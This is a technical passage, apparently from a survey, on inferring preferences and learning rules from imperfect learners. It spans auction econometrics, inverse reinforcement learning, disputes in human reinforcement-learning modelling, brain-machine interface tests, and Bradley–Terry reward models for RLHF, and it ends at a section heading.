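For example, imagine a florist who is still experimenting and bids €1 on half the days and €3 on the other half. On average, the florist gets 10 clicks and pays €15 a day.

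| Fixed bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day | ΔP | ΔC | Condition on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 6 | €4 | −4 | −€11 | v ≥ 2.75 − ε/4 |
| €2 | 11 | €14 | +1 | −€1 | v ≤ ε − 1 |
| €3 | 14 | €26 | +4 | +€11 | v ≤ 2.75 + ε/4 |

No value of v meets all three conditions if ε is below €3 a day. At €3, only a value of €2 per click fits. At €4, any value from €1.75 to €3 fits, and at €5 the range is €1.50 to €4. Because each condition is linear in v and ε, the pairs that fit the bids form a convex region, which gets wider as ε increases. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that if clicks and costs change smoothly enough with the bid, the error in estimating this region from N sampled auctions shrinks at least as fast as (ln N / N)^(1/3). Equilibrium methods do only slightly better, so the weaker assumption requires little extra data.

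To get a single number from the region, the observer needs another rule, and different rules give different numbers. The florist's regret in euros is smallest if a click is worth €2. But as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned, it is smallest if a click is worth €4, because the florist then earns €25 a day out of a possible €30. Depending on the rule, the observer could conclude that the florist bids about what a click is worth or half of that.

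Nekipelov and colleagues minimise the share. They applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing, some of which changed their bids several times an hour. In a typical account, the average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. Almost 30% of the ads fitted the model with practically no regret. For the others, the smallest share that would fit was spread almost evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that these advertisers were still learning. The researchers could not check the inferred values because they did not know the true ones.

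### Bidders with assigned values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, had the data for such a check. In an earlier experiment, 120 people had competed in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes. The researchers had given each person a value between 21 and 45 coins per click. Half the participants knew their value, and the others had to work it out from their earnings. The participants never settled into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often, even under a payment rule that makes it best to bid one's true value. But their regret fell over time.

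Nisan and Noti inferred each person's value from the second half of the session by choosing the value that gave the lowest regret. Under the payment rule that rewards truthful bids, the typical error was 23%, the same as from averaging each person's bids. Under the rule that search engines commonly use, it was 26%, compared with 29% and 31% for two equilibrium methods. The weaker assumption therefore did at least as well as the stronger ones, although none of the methods was very accurate.

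People with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. The low-value bidders kept bidding for good positions that were not worth the price to them. The method treated their high bids as evidence of a high value, and under the commonly used payment rule it overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. This is a problem for regret-based inference because the assumption was least accurate for people with a particular kind of goal. High regret was also a poor sign that someone was still early in learning, since these people had already taken part in hundreds of auctions.

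A refinement of the method uses how quickly regret rises on either side of its lowest point. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume that people are more likely to behave in ways that give lower regret. They average all the candidate values, weighting each by exp(−λ × regret). In one of their examples, the observer infers a hidden payoff in a game that people played 200 times. Regret is lowest, at 0.12, for a payoff of 13. It rises to only 0.33 at 10 but to 1.47 at 16, so values below 13 get more weight than values above it. With λ = 3, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

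Over 108 sessions of such games, this method reduced the average error from 2.84 to 2.04. In the auction experiment, it reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.4 coins under one payment rule and from 6.3 to 3.9 under the other. These improvements come from a stronger assumption, since the observer again has a formula for how likely each kind of behaviour is, and must choose λ and a prior over the values. If λ is close to 0, the estimate is just the average of the prior.

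### The best action and nothing else

In an ad auction, the observer knows what each bid would have cost, so they can measure the value of a click in euros. Without prices, the observer can infer much less from low regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove with a simple example. Suppose a person can watch thrillers or comedies and always watches thrillers. The person has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if both are worth 0.5. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases and so must make the same guesses. These two reward functions are 0.71 apart, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences. Whatever the observer guesses, the total error after T steps is therefore at least 0.35 × T for one of them, so watching for longer doesn't bring the average error towards zero in both cases.

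Unlike most real learners, the person in this proof never explores. But the no-regret assumption allows such a person, so the observer needs a further assumption to rule them out. In Guo and colleagues' work, the observer knows how the learner explores, so it can estimate the value of the other actions.

An observer who knows nothing about exploration can still copy the learner. At each step, the observer guesses that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Anyone who acted on these guesses would make the same choices as the learner, one step later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss after T steps is at most

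1 + f(T)

where f(T) is the bound on the learner's regret and the 1 covers the first guess. If f(T) is √T, the loss over 10,000 steps is at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. When there are several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each one, and the number of states replaces the 1.

This would be good enough for a film service that can always offer thrillers. If the service lost the rights to them, it would have no guarantee of choosing correctly between comedies and documentaries.

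Changing prices would provide some of the missing information. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose options have known costs that vary over time. If someone rents a thriller when it costs 0.2 more than a comedy, but rents the comedy when the difference is 0.3, the thriller is worth between 0.2 and 0.3 more to them, give or take the regret on those two choices. Predicting the most common past choice would no longer be enough, because the best option depends on the current costs.

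Their observer keeps every list of values that would explain the choices so far without exceeding the regret bound. At each step, it picks the option that is best under the largest share of these lists. They prove that the observer's own regret is at most a constant times

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × ln T

where k is the number of options. For a learner with a regret of at most √T, the observer's average loss therefore tends to zero. With ten options, however, k⁴ is 10,000, so the guarantee is informative only for very long records.

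### Learners that keep making mistakes

To recover the sizes of the rewards without using prices, Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a different assumption. Their learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and its estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than T. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the counts to rewards:

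difference in reward between two actions = (1/β) × ln(count of the first / count of the second)

Suppose β = 2 and someone has watched 600 thrillers, 300 comedies and 100 documentaries. The observer infers that a thriller is worth 0.35 more than a comedy and 0.90 more than a documentary. The person based some early choices on poor estimates, which distorts the counts, but these choices become a smaller share of the total over time. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, like √(T × ln T), and the average error per step tends to zero. The same method works with several states, although the observer then recovers action values instead of rewards.

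With a fixed β, this learner is not a no-regret learner, because it keeps making mistakes even after its estimates are perfect. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β = 2, it loses an average of 0.119 per step forever. The observer learns the sizes of the rewards from these mistakes, so the guarantee weakens when mistakes are rare. The error bound is divided by the probability of the least likely action, which makes it about 22,000 times larger at β = 10.

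Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better method exists. It would predict a Boltzmann policy at each step, and the total divergence between the predicted and true policies would be at most a constant times

β × √(number of actions × T)

They make a similar conjecture for problems with several states. The divergence at any step is at most 2β times the largest error in the rewards, so their proven result limits the divergence once the learner has tried every action. But that limit includes the factor for unlikely actions, which the conjectured limit omits. A proof of the conjecture would also guarantee that the observer can find the best action.

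### Beliefs instead of rewards

Someone watching a friend play slot machines might only want to know what the friend currently believes about them. Petriconi and colleagues try to recover these beliefs, whether or not they are correct, from the friend's choices. They assume that the friend chooses at random in roughly the way described by a reference rule:

probability of machine a = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

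Here μ(a) is the friend's estimate of the machine's average payout, and σ(a) is the friend's uncertainty about it. The function v is known and increasing, such as the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and the number κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the kind of learner they study, the uncertainty depends only on how often the friend has played each machine, not on the payouts. An observer who knows the friend's initial uncertainty and how noisy the payouts are can therefore calculate σ.

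Reversing v then gives the difference that the friend believes exists between the most-played machine, m, and any other machine:

μ(m) − μ(a) = σ(m) × v⁻¹(probability of m) − σ(a) × v⁻¹(probability of a)

Suppose there are two machines. The friend's uncertainty is 0.2 for the favourite and 0.5 for the other, and the friend plays the favourite with probability 0.8. If v is the normal curve, v⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and v⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. The friend therefore believes that the favourite pays 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.59 more on average.

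The observer has to estimate these probabilities, and small errors become serious once the friend settles on a favourite. An error of 0.005 changes the inferred difference by about 0.013 when the probability is 0.8, but by at least 0.11 when it is 0.99 and the uncertainties are the same. If the observer never sees the friend play the other machine, they might estimate its probability as 0 and infer an infinite difference. A friend who is nearly certain to choose the favourite could hold any of a wide range of beliefs about the other machine.

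Petriconi and colleagues therefore attempt the inversion only in rounds where the friend plays a machine other than the favourite and both machines have a probability of at least some threshold γ. Even then, one choice is not enough to estimate a probability. Estimation is easiest for a learner that updates its beliefs only after each batch of plays, as some automated systems do. For four machines and ten batches of 2,000 plays, the researchers' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.043 of the true one. A person who updates after every play makes only one choice under each set of beliefs. The researchers also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20 to 100 choices, but they have no guarantee for that method.

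Petriconi and colleagues prove that if the friend uses a different algorithm, the error stays small as long as that algorithm's choice probabilities and internal estimates are close to those of the reference rule. They then tried the inversion in simulation on three other algorithms, including Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible average payout for each machine from its beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. With two or four machines, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for an algorithm called Maillard sampling. Using the wrong curve for v caused a limited error. When the observer was given an initial variance for one machine that was wrong by a factor of up to four, the errors were largest early on and generally faded as the learner gained experience.

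The tests of mismatched algorithms covered only fairly easy cases. The observer had the exact choice probabilities, and Petriconi and colleagues left out runs in which the mismatch was too large for their theorem to apply. They also set γ to 0.4, so a round counted only if the learner had a probability of at least 0.4 of choosing each of two machines. Neither probability could then exceed 0.6, so the tests measured the inversion only when the learner was almost evenly divided between two machines. With eight machines, few rounds qualified, and in one comparison only three of 100 runs met the theorem's condition. The average error over all rounds was small in these cases because excluded rounds counted as zero error. Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading the small average as better inference.

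### Several imperfect agents

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine evidence from several agents that share a goal but are bad at different things. The observer declares a limit on how far each agent's policy falls short of the best one, and keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. The auction method uses the same kind of constraint for one bidder's whole record, with ε as the limit. Kim and colleagues' agents follow fixed policies, but an observer could treat a learner's average behaviour in the same way.

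In the earlier example, there are three routes to work. The hill road takes 10 minutes and climbs 90 metres, the flat river path takes 16 minutes, and the flat main road takes 13. Two cyclists have the same tastes, and both find every ten metres of climbing as bad as x extra minutes. One splits her trips equally between the hill road and the main road, and the other splits his equally between the river path and the main road. The observer knows that, compared with always taking the best route, she loses at most 2.1 minutes per trip on average and he loses at most 1.5.

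Her trips take an average of 11.5 + 4.5x minutes. If x is at least 1/3, the main road is the best route and she loses 4.5x − 1.5 minutes, so x can be at most 0.8. His trips take an average of 14.5 minutes. If x were below 1/3, the hill road would be best and he would lose 4.5 − 9x minutes, which is more than 1.5. So x must be between 1/3 and 0.8. The main road is the best route for every value in that range, although neither cyclist takes it on more than half of their trips.

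Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents can only shrink the set of possible reward functions if the limits are correct. They also show that, even if no agent is nearly optimal, the set can come close to containing only reward functions that make the truly best policy optimal. This requires the agents' experience to cover enough of the environment and some of the declared limits to be nearly exact.

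They tested the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each agent knew only one of them. They measured how much worse the truly best policy scored than the optimal policy under the inferred reward function. This gap shrank from 0.389 with one agent to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that treats agents as noisily optimal, it shrank only from 0.564 to 0.550. Only one of the 20 agents knew about any given shortcut, so the pooled behaviour made shortcuts look not worth taking.

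Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems using five tools. Each simulated agent could use only one tool correctly. When the model learned from all five agents, it scored the correct answer above a near miss in 75% of comparisons. The standard method averaged 32% across the different numbers of agents, which is worse than guessing.

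Declared limits that are too loose leave the set large, but limits that are too tight can do more harm. Suppose the true value of x is 0.8, but the observer declares that the first cyclist loses at most 1 minute per trip. This lowers the upper end of the range from 0.8 to 0.56, which excludes the true value. Now suppose the main road closes. With x = 0.8, the hill road is as bad as 17.2 minutes on the flat, so both cyclists would prefer the 16-minute river path. But for every value still in the observer's range, the hill road is at most as bad as 15 minutes on the flat, so the observer would confidently send them over the hill. With the correct limit, the range would include values that favour each route, and the observer could see that the data are not enough to choose between them.

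An observer can sometimes tell that a limit is too tight. If the observer assumed that the second cyclist loses at most 1 minute, no value of x would fit. But the mistake about the first cyclist leaves a plausible range for x, so the observer has no sign that anything is wrong.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results on validation data. That check requires an independent way to tell good results from bad ones, which an observer still trying to infer the goal may not have.

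### Choosing an assumption

| Assumption | What else the observer needs | What the observer can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret, with known prices (Nekipelov and colleagues) | The clicks and cost that each alternative bid would have brought | A range of values per click | In an experiment, people with low values had high regret |
| Low regret, without prices (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Nothing | Choices nearly as good as the learner's | No information about how much other actions are worth |
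| Boltzmann choice with improving estimates (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | β | The sizes of the rewards, up to a constant | Weak guarantees when some actions are rare |
| A rule close to a known random one (Petriconi and colleagues) | Choice probabilities, initial uncertainty and payout noise | The learner's current beliefs | Fails once the learner settles |
| A limit on each agent's shortfall (Kim and colleagues) | Correct limits and a model of the environment | A set of reward functions | A limit that is too tight can exclude the true goal |

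The right approach depends partly on how the observer will use the answer. An assistant that only has to repeat a person's favourite choice can copy them, but one that has to find a substitute must know how large the rewards are. Learning that requires prices, a learner that keeps making mistakes, or several agents with different weaknesses.

Predicting what a learner will do next also requires a learning rule. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) point out in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* that forecasting an advertiser's next bid requires knowing both what a click is worth to the advertiser and how the advertiser responds to experience. Using two weeks of data on thousands of Bing advertisers, they first estimated the value of a click from regret alone, without assuming a particular rule. To forecast bids, they then used the gradient rule that Ramponi and colleagues assume, in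 which each advertiser moves the bid in the direction that raises profit, and estimated the learning rate from past bids.

In stable conditions, these forecasts were about as accurate as those from machine learning methods that used only patterns in past bids, and they were more accurate when the market changed between the training and test data. They also beat forecasts based on the assumption that advertisers always choose the best bid against the latest competition.

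The forecasts improved again when Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for advertisers who value having their ads seen as well as clicked on. Assuming low regret would not have made up for leaving this out, because the observer still has to decide in advance what an agent might value.

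## Estimating the learning rule itself in animals and people

Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that their advertisers followed a gradient rule and estimated only its learning rate. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to work out from data which rule a person or animal follows. They have an advantage over most observers because they design the task, set the rewards and can repeat the experiment with hundreds of people.

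### Fitting and comparing rules

Researchers usually start with a list of candidate models, each combining a learning rule with a choice rule. Each model gives a probability for every choice based on the earlier choices and rewards, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. For each person, the researchers look for the parameters, such as α and β, that maximize this likelihood.

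A model with more parameters can fit noise as well as real patterns, so researchers prefer to compare models on choices they did not use for fitting. Suppose that over 200 such choices, one model gives the person's actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.62 and another gives them 0.60. The first model makes the full set of choices (0.62 / 0.60)²⁰⁰, or about 700, times as likely, which strongly favours it even though neither model predicts a single choice much better than a coin toss.

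Researchers who want to use every choice for fitting often penalise extra parameters instead. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × ln(likelihood)

and lower is better, so an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including.

The researcher next runs a recovery test by simulating choices from each model, fitting all the models to each simulated record, and counting how often the model that produced the record scores best. If a wrong model often scores best, either the task cannot separate the rules or the criterion for comparing models is unsuitable. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used such a test to choose between AIC and a stricter criterion, and found that the stricter one penalised complex models too heavily.

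A recovery test covers only the rules being compared. If people follow a rule that nobody has proposed, the comparison will still produce a winner, so researchers also simulate the winning model with the parameters they fitted to real people and check whether the simulations reproduce the kinds of mistakes those people made.

### Good news or repetition

The estimated learning rule can depend heavily on the list of candidate rules, as a long dispute about human learning shows. In many experiments, people seemed to learn more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones. But people also tend to repeat their choices whatever the result, and the two tendencies can produce similar patterns of choices.

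Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, give equations for both. In the asymmetric model, the Rescorla–Wagner rule has two learning rates:

new estimate = old estimate + α⁺ × (reward − old estimate), if the reward is at least as high as the old estimate

new estimate = old estimate + α⁻ × (reward − old estimate), if it is lower

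In the repetition model, one learning rate applies to all results, but each option also has a trace, C, that records how often the person has chosen it lately:

new trace of the chosen option = old trace + τ × (1 − old trace)

new trace of the other option = old trace − τ × old trace

The traces then affect the next choice alongside the estimates:

Probability of left = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q_left − Q_right) − φ × (C_left − C_right)))

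Here φ is the strength of the tendency to repeat choices, and τ sets how quickly the influence of old choices fades. If τ is 1, only the last choice counts.

Suppose someone has pressed only the left of two buttons, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. All estimates and traces start at 0, and β is 2. The learning rate is 0.5, except that the asymmetric learner has an α⁻ of 0.2. For the repeating learner, τ is 0.5 and φ is 1.2. Each learner presses left again with these probabilities:

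| Results so far | Equal learning, no repetition | Learns less from losses | Equal learning, with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.269 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Win, then loss | 0.378 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Two losses | 0.182 | 0.327 | 0.354 |
| Win | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.832 |

The last two columns are identical in the first two rows and close in the third. They differ more after a win, but a researcher who also fits β and the learning rates can remove part of that difference.

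The two explanations imply different estimates of the button's value. After a win and a loss, the asymmetric learner's estimate is 0.2, so they press the button because they think it is better than the untried one. The repeating learner's estimate is −0.25, so they press it even though they think it is worse. An observer who used the wrong model would therefore get the sign of the person's estimate wrong.

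Repetition can also be mistaken for attraction. In *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, people chose between avatars that reacted positively or negatively. The study attributes the pursuit of an avatar that usually rejects the person to a tendency to repeat earlier choices, but an observer could take the same behavior as a sign of strong desire.

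### Reanalysing the evidence for asymmetry

Katahira showed in 2018 that fitting the asymmetric model to a simulated learner with equal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices produces a false difference between the rates. Sugawara and Katahira found that fitting the repetition model to an asymmetric learner also produces a false tendency to repeat. They proposed a hybrid model with both mechanisms, which identified the correct mechanism in their simulations.

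They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people chose between pairs of symbols to earn points. In one part, people saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and in the other they saw both results. The usual bias appeared in both parts under the asymmetric model but disappeared under the hybrid model. The bias remained when the trace included only the last choice, as in the control that Palminteri and colleagues had used in an influential 2017 study. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed the 2017 data with a longer trace, most of the bias disappeared there too.

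In a second older dataset, from a task with risky options, people learned more from bad results than from good ones, and this difference remained under the same analysis. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers disagree even on the direction of the bias.

Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which covers nine experiments with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding a gradual perseveration trace to the model reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in all of them combined.

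The reply relied on the hybrid model to separate the two mechanisms. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested whether the model could do so. They fitted the repetition model to participants' choices in ten experiments, used the fitted parameters to simulate new choices, and then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices. The simulated learners had equal learning rates by construction, yet the hybrid model's estimates showed a bias towards good news in nearly every experiment.

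Part of the error came from the fitting method, which assumed in advance that φ was probably close to 0. This made the estimated tendency to repeat too weak, and the fitted learning rates became unequal to compensate. Dropping that assumption reduced the false bias, but in simulations of one common task the bias did not disappear until each simulated participant had made about 7,000 choices, whereas the real participants had made between 96 and 720.

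Sugawara and Katahira's own recovery test had not revealed this problem because they ran it on only one task, with parameters they had chosen themselves. A recovery test is more informative when the simulated people resemble the real ones, as they do in Vidal-Perez and colleagues' procedure.

They also used their simulations to build a new statistical test. For each experiment, they estimated how large a false bias repetition alone would produce, then checked whether the measured bias was larger. It was larger in five of the ten experiments, or in four if they measured the bias relative to the overall speed of learning. Across all ten, the evidence for a real bias was strong. Most likely, people both learn with a bias and tend to repeat their choices, and many estimates of the bias are too high.

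Individual estimates are harder to trust. If people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat choices more than others do, fitting the hybrid model could make them wrongly appear to learn less from bad results.

Changing the experiment may work better than refining the statistics. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task with four options. Two pay 2 on average and two pay 1, and in each pair one option's payouts vary more. People first choose between a good option and a bad one, and see both results. Someone who gives more weight to results that confirm their choices will overrate the more variable good option, because its unusually high payouts count for more. They will underrate the more variable bad option, because they usually reject it and its unusually low payouts confirm that they were right. People then choose between the two good options and between the two bad ones, without seeing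 any results. Someone who merely repeats earlier choices should have no preference in either case, because they have chosen both good options about equally often. So far, the evidence that this works comes from simulations.

### Habit and working memory

Both sides of that dispute assume that people learn the value of each option from rewards. Collins tests this assumption with a task that separates this kind of learning from short-term memory.

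In each block, participants saw two to six pictures, such as animals, and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each one, with 10 to 15 tries per picture. People can remember what worked for two or three pictures, but they cannot hold all six in memory, so they have to rely more on a slower process. Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 people, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia.

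Mistakes were the most informative choices. Every picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from rewards should be less likely to press the one that has failed more often. People did avoid their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets that included blocks of six pictures, they no longer seemed to avoid them in those blocks. Late in learning, participants in two datasets were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to press the other wrong key. Extra randomness could not explain this, because enough randomness to hide the effect of past errors would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

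Collins explains these results with a mixture of two processes:

Probability of a key = w × probability from memory + (1 − w) × probability from the slow process

The memory process stores a correct answer at once but forgets it quickly, and its weight w falls when the number of pictures exceeds the person's capacity. The slow process keeps a number, initially 1/3, for each pair of picture and key. It records a result for each press and uses that result to update the number by the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

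A reward learner would record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. In Collins's best-fitting model, the slow process recorded 1 for both. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a wrong press lowers that press's value from 0.33 to 0.30 in the reward learner but raises it to 0.40 in Collins's model. The slow process therefore acts as a habit, strengthening whatever the person does.

This model had the best AIC in all six datasets in which feedback was always accurate, and in the seventh, where 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials. Collins's simulations of the model reproduced the pattern of mistakes that real participants made, but simulations with a reward learner in place of the habit did not.

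The habit process cannot find good actions by itself. In a simulated choice between two options, it did no better than chance. But when a simple memory of the last results guided half of each decision, the simulated agent chose the better option more often, which strengthened the habit of choosing it. The habit process then looked much like a reward learner. Most studies of reward learning use tasks with two options, where only one error is possible, so researchers could easily have mistaken habit for reward learning.

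Collins does not rule out reward learning altogether. A model with memory, habit and reward learning could also reproduce the mistakes, although its extra parameters did not improve the fit enough to offset the AIC penalty. Reward learning might also play a larger part in other tasks. The comparison used AIC instead of held-out choices, but the recovery tests and the pattern of mistakes make it unlikely that the habit model scored better only because it was more flexible.

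An observer trying to infer goals could mistake a habit for a genuine preference, because both can persist in a new setting. Neuroscience News reports an analysis of 15 datasets from over 700 people in which options that people had often chosen remained attractive in new contexts, even when better ones were available.

### Searching beyond a list

Collins had to think of the habit rule before testing it. A researcher who has a good candidate rule but no others to compare it with can learn less. Krishnagopal and Latham (2021), in *Encoding priors in the brain*, modelled mice that turned a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. The pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, and the favoured side switched without warning after about 50 trials. Their simulated mouse, which learned by policy gradient and had occasional lapses of attention, adjusted to each switch in about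 ten trials, as real mice do. Policy gradient is therefore a plausible rule for mice, but another rule might adjust just as quickly, and they did not fit any other rule.

Neural networks can be used to search for learning rules that nobody has written down. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replace one part of an ordinary psychological model, such as the formula that updates an estimate, with a neural network. They train the network on people's choices to find the most general form of that part, which lets them check whether each part is necessary and whether the parts together are sufficient. Their work casts doubt on the common assumption that a few running estimates both summarise past rewards and determine the next choice.

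The approach is easier to interpret than training one large network to predict everything, because each small network has a limited function. Suppose researchers used a small network to model the slow process in Collins's task, with the old number, the chosen key and the result as inputs. If people are forming habits, the trained network should raise the number after an error as well as after a correct answer, even if none of the researchers had considered that rule.

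The researchers would still have to interpret the number. They could treat it as the strength of a habit or the value of an action, and training a network only to predict choices would give them no reason to prefer either interpretation.

### Changes in the brain during learning

Brain recordings can add evidence about the learning rule beyond what choices provide. For example, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a study of dopamine, a chemical that many researchers link to unexpected rewards. The study found that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, instead tracked how unexpected an action was. Such a signal could train habits without any information about rewards.

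*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes a more direct test. In a brain–machine interface, electrodes record an animal's neurons, and a computer uses a formula called the decoder to turn their activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the decoder and so knows exactly how each neuron affects the cursor. Once the animal has learned one decoder, the experimenter can switch to another and watch the animal learn again.

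Portes and colleagues compare two ways in which the brain could do this. In supervised learning, it works out which neurons should change by using an internal model of how each neuron moves the cursor, which will be somewhat wrong after the switch. In reinforcement learning, it relies on random variation in activity and reinforces whatever brings the cursor closer to the target. This is slower and noisier, but on average it changes the neurons in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

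In a simplified example with two neurons, suppose the new decoder moves the cursor to the right by 0.6 for each unit of activity in the first neuron and by 0.8 for each unit in the second. The animal's internal model credits only the first. If the cursor stops too far to the left, supervised learning will increase the first neuron's activity, while reinforcement learning will on average increase both, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. The cursor moves to the right in either case, so its improvement does not reveal the rule. The recordings can, through the similarity between the observed and predicted changes:

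similarity = (sum over neurons of observed change × predicted change) / (size of the observed change × size of the predicted change)

where size again means the square root of the sum of squares. If the first neuron's activity rises by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1, the similarity is 0.99 for supervised learning and 0.68 for reinforcement learning.

Real neurons also affect one another from moment to moment, so Portes and colleagues look at changes in how activity at one time step leads to activity at the next. They estimate these changes from recordings made before and after learning, and compare them with the changes they predict from the cursor's errors during learning.

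In simulated networks with known learning rules, the method identified the right rule if the internal model differed enough from the new decoder. The experimenter could use an estimate of the internal model based on the animal's use of the old decoder, which was good enough unless the two decoders were very similar. If the internal model improved with practice, supervised learning and reinforcement learning became impossible to tell apart later in learning. Strong visual feedback could make the method misidentify reinforcement learning, and the method could not reliably identify supervised learning if the random activity varied in only a few directions.

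Applying the method to animals would probably require recording from many neurons over a long time. A real brain might also use both rules in different places, or a rule of neither type. Even so, the method has an advantage over comparing models of choices, because two rules that produce the same improvement can predict different changes in the neurons.

### When a better prediction leaves the goal open

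To predict how the neurons will change, Portes and colleagues need the distance between the cursor and the target, which they can calculate because they set the target. If a monkey wanted to move the cursor somewhere else, the predictions for both rules would be wrong. Their method identifies a learning rule when the goal is known. Jacq, Ramponi and their colleagues address the reverse problem of recovering a goal when the rule is known.

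In most models of people's choices, the researcher also assumes the goal, entering 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and then estimates the learning rates. Suppose a first loss lowers someone's estimate from 0 to −0.2. With a reward of −1, the learning rate for losses must be 0.2. But the person could also have a learning rate of 0.5 and mind the loss only 40% as much as the researcher assumes, since 0.5 × −0.4 is also −0.2. If the researcher treats the size of the loss as unknown, they can use later choices to tell these explanations apart, because the updates differ once the estimate has moved away from 0. Even then, they cannot use choices to distinguish a learner from one whose rewards and direction of learning are both reversed.

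Better predictions can still correct mistakes about what a person wants. An observer who accounts for people's tendency to repeat actions will not assume that someone likes a button merely because they keep pressing it. In Collins's task, an observer who knew about habits would not infer from a repeated mistake that the person prefers the wrong key.

But the slow process in Collins's winning model has the same form as a reward learner that values an error as highly as a correct answer. People in the blocks of six pictures may therefore have learned from rewards in the ordinary way and not cared whether they were right. This reading and the habit reading give the same probability for every key press, so no amount of held-out data could favour one over the other. The reason to call the process a habit is that the same people avoided repeating their mistakes when they had only two or three pictures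 to remember.

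## Reward models trained on human judgements

As part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models train reward models on people's choices between two results, usually two answers to the same prompt. Because people are asked which result they prefer, developers don't have to decide whether a repeated action, such as a key press, was a habit. They still need a behavioural model, in this case a formula for how a judge chooses, to turn the choices into scores.

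### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(the judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. The reward model's training adjusts the scores to maximise the log-likelihood of all the judges' choices:

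sum over comparisons of ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions of language models. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the judge preferred this answer. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the comparison contributes ln 0.5 = −0.693 to the log-likelihood. Increasing the preferred answer's score by 1 raises the contribution to ln 0.731 = −0.313. Because one network scores every answer, this change also affects the scores of similar answers. The judge's choice doesn't show whether they liked the name, the caution or both, so the network has to learn this from other comparisons.

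Adding 100 to every answer's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. These differences add, so if judges prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C equally often, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88.1% of the time.

This prediction assumes that judges' preferences are fixed, that their noise depends only on the difference in score, and that they all have the same idea of what they are judging. Suppose half the judges are careful, with β = 3, and the other half choose at random. If A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C, the group as a whole prefers A to B 72.6% of the time and A to C only 74.9% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each pair separately would give gaps of 0.98 and 1.09, although the true second gap is twice the first.

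Judges may also understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" could mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each judge the same question twice would not reveal this, because each could apply their own meaning consistently.

### Good outcomes or good decisions

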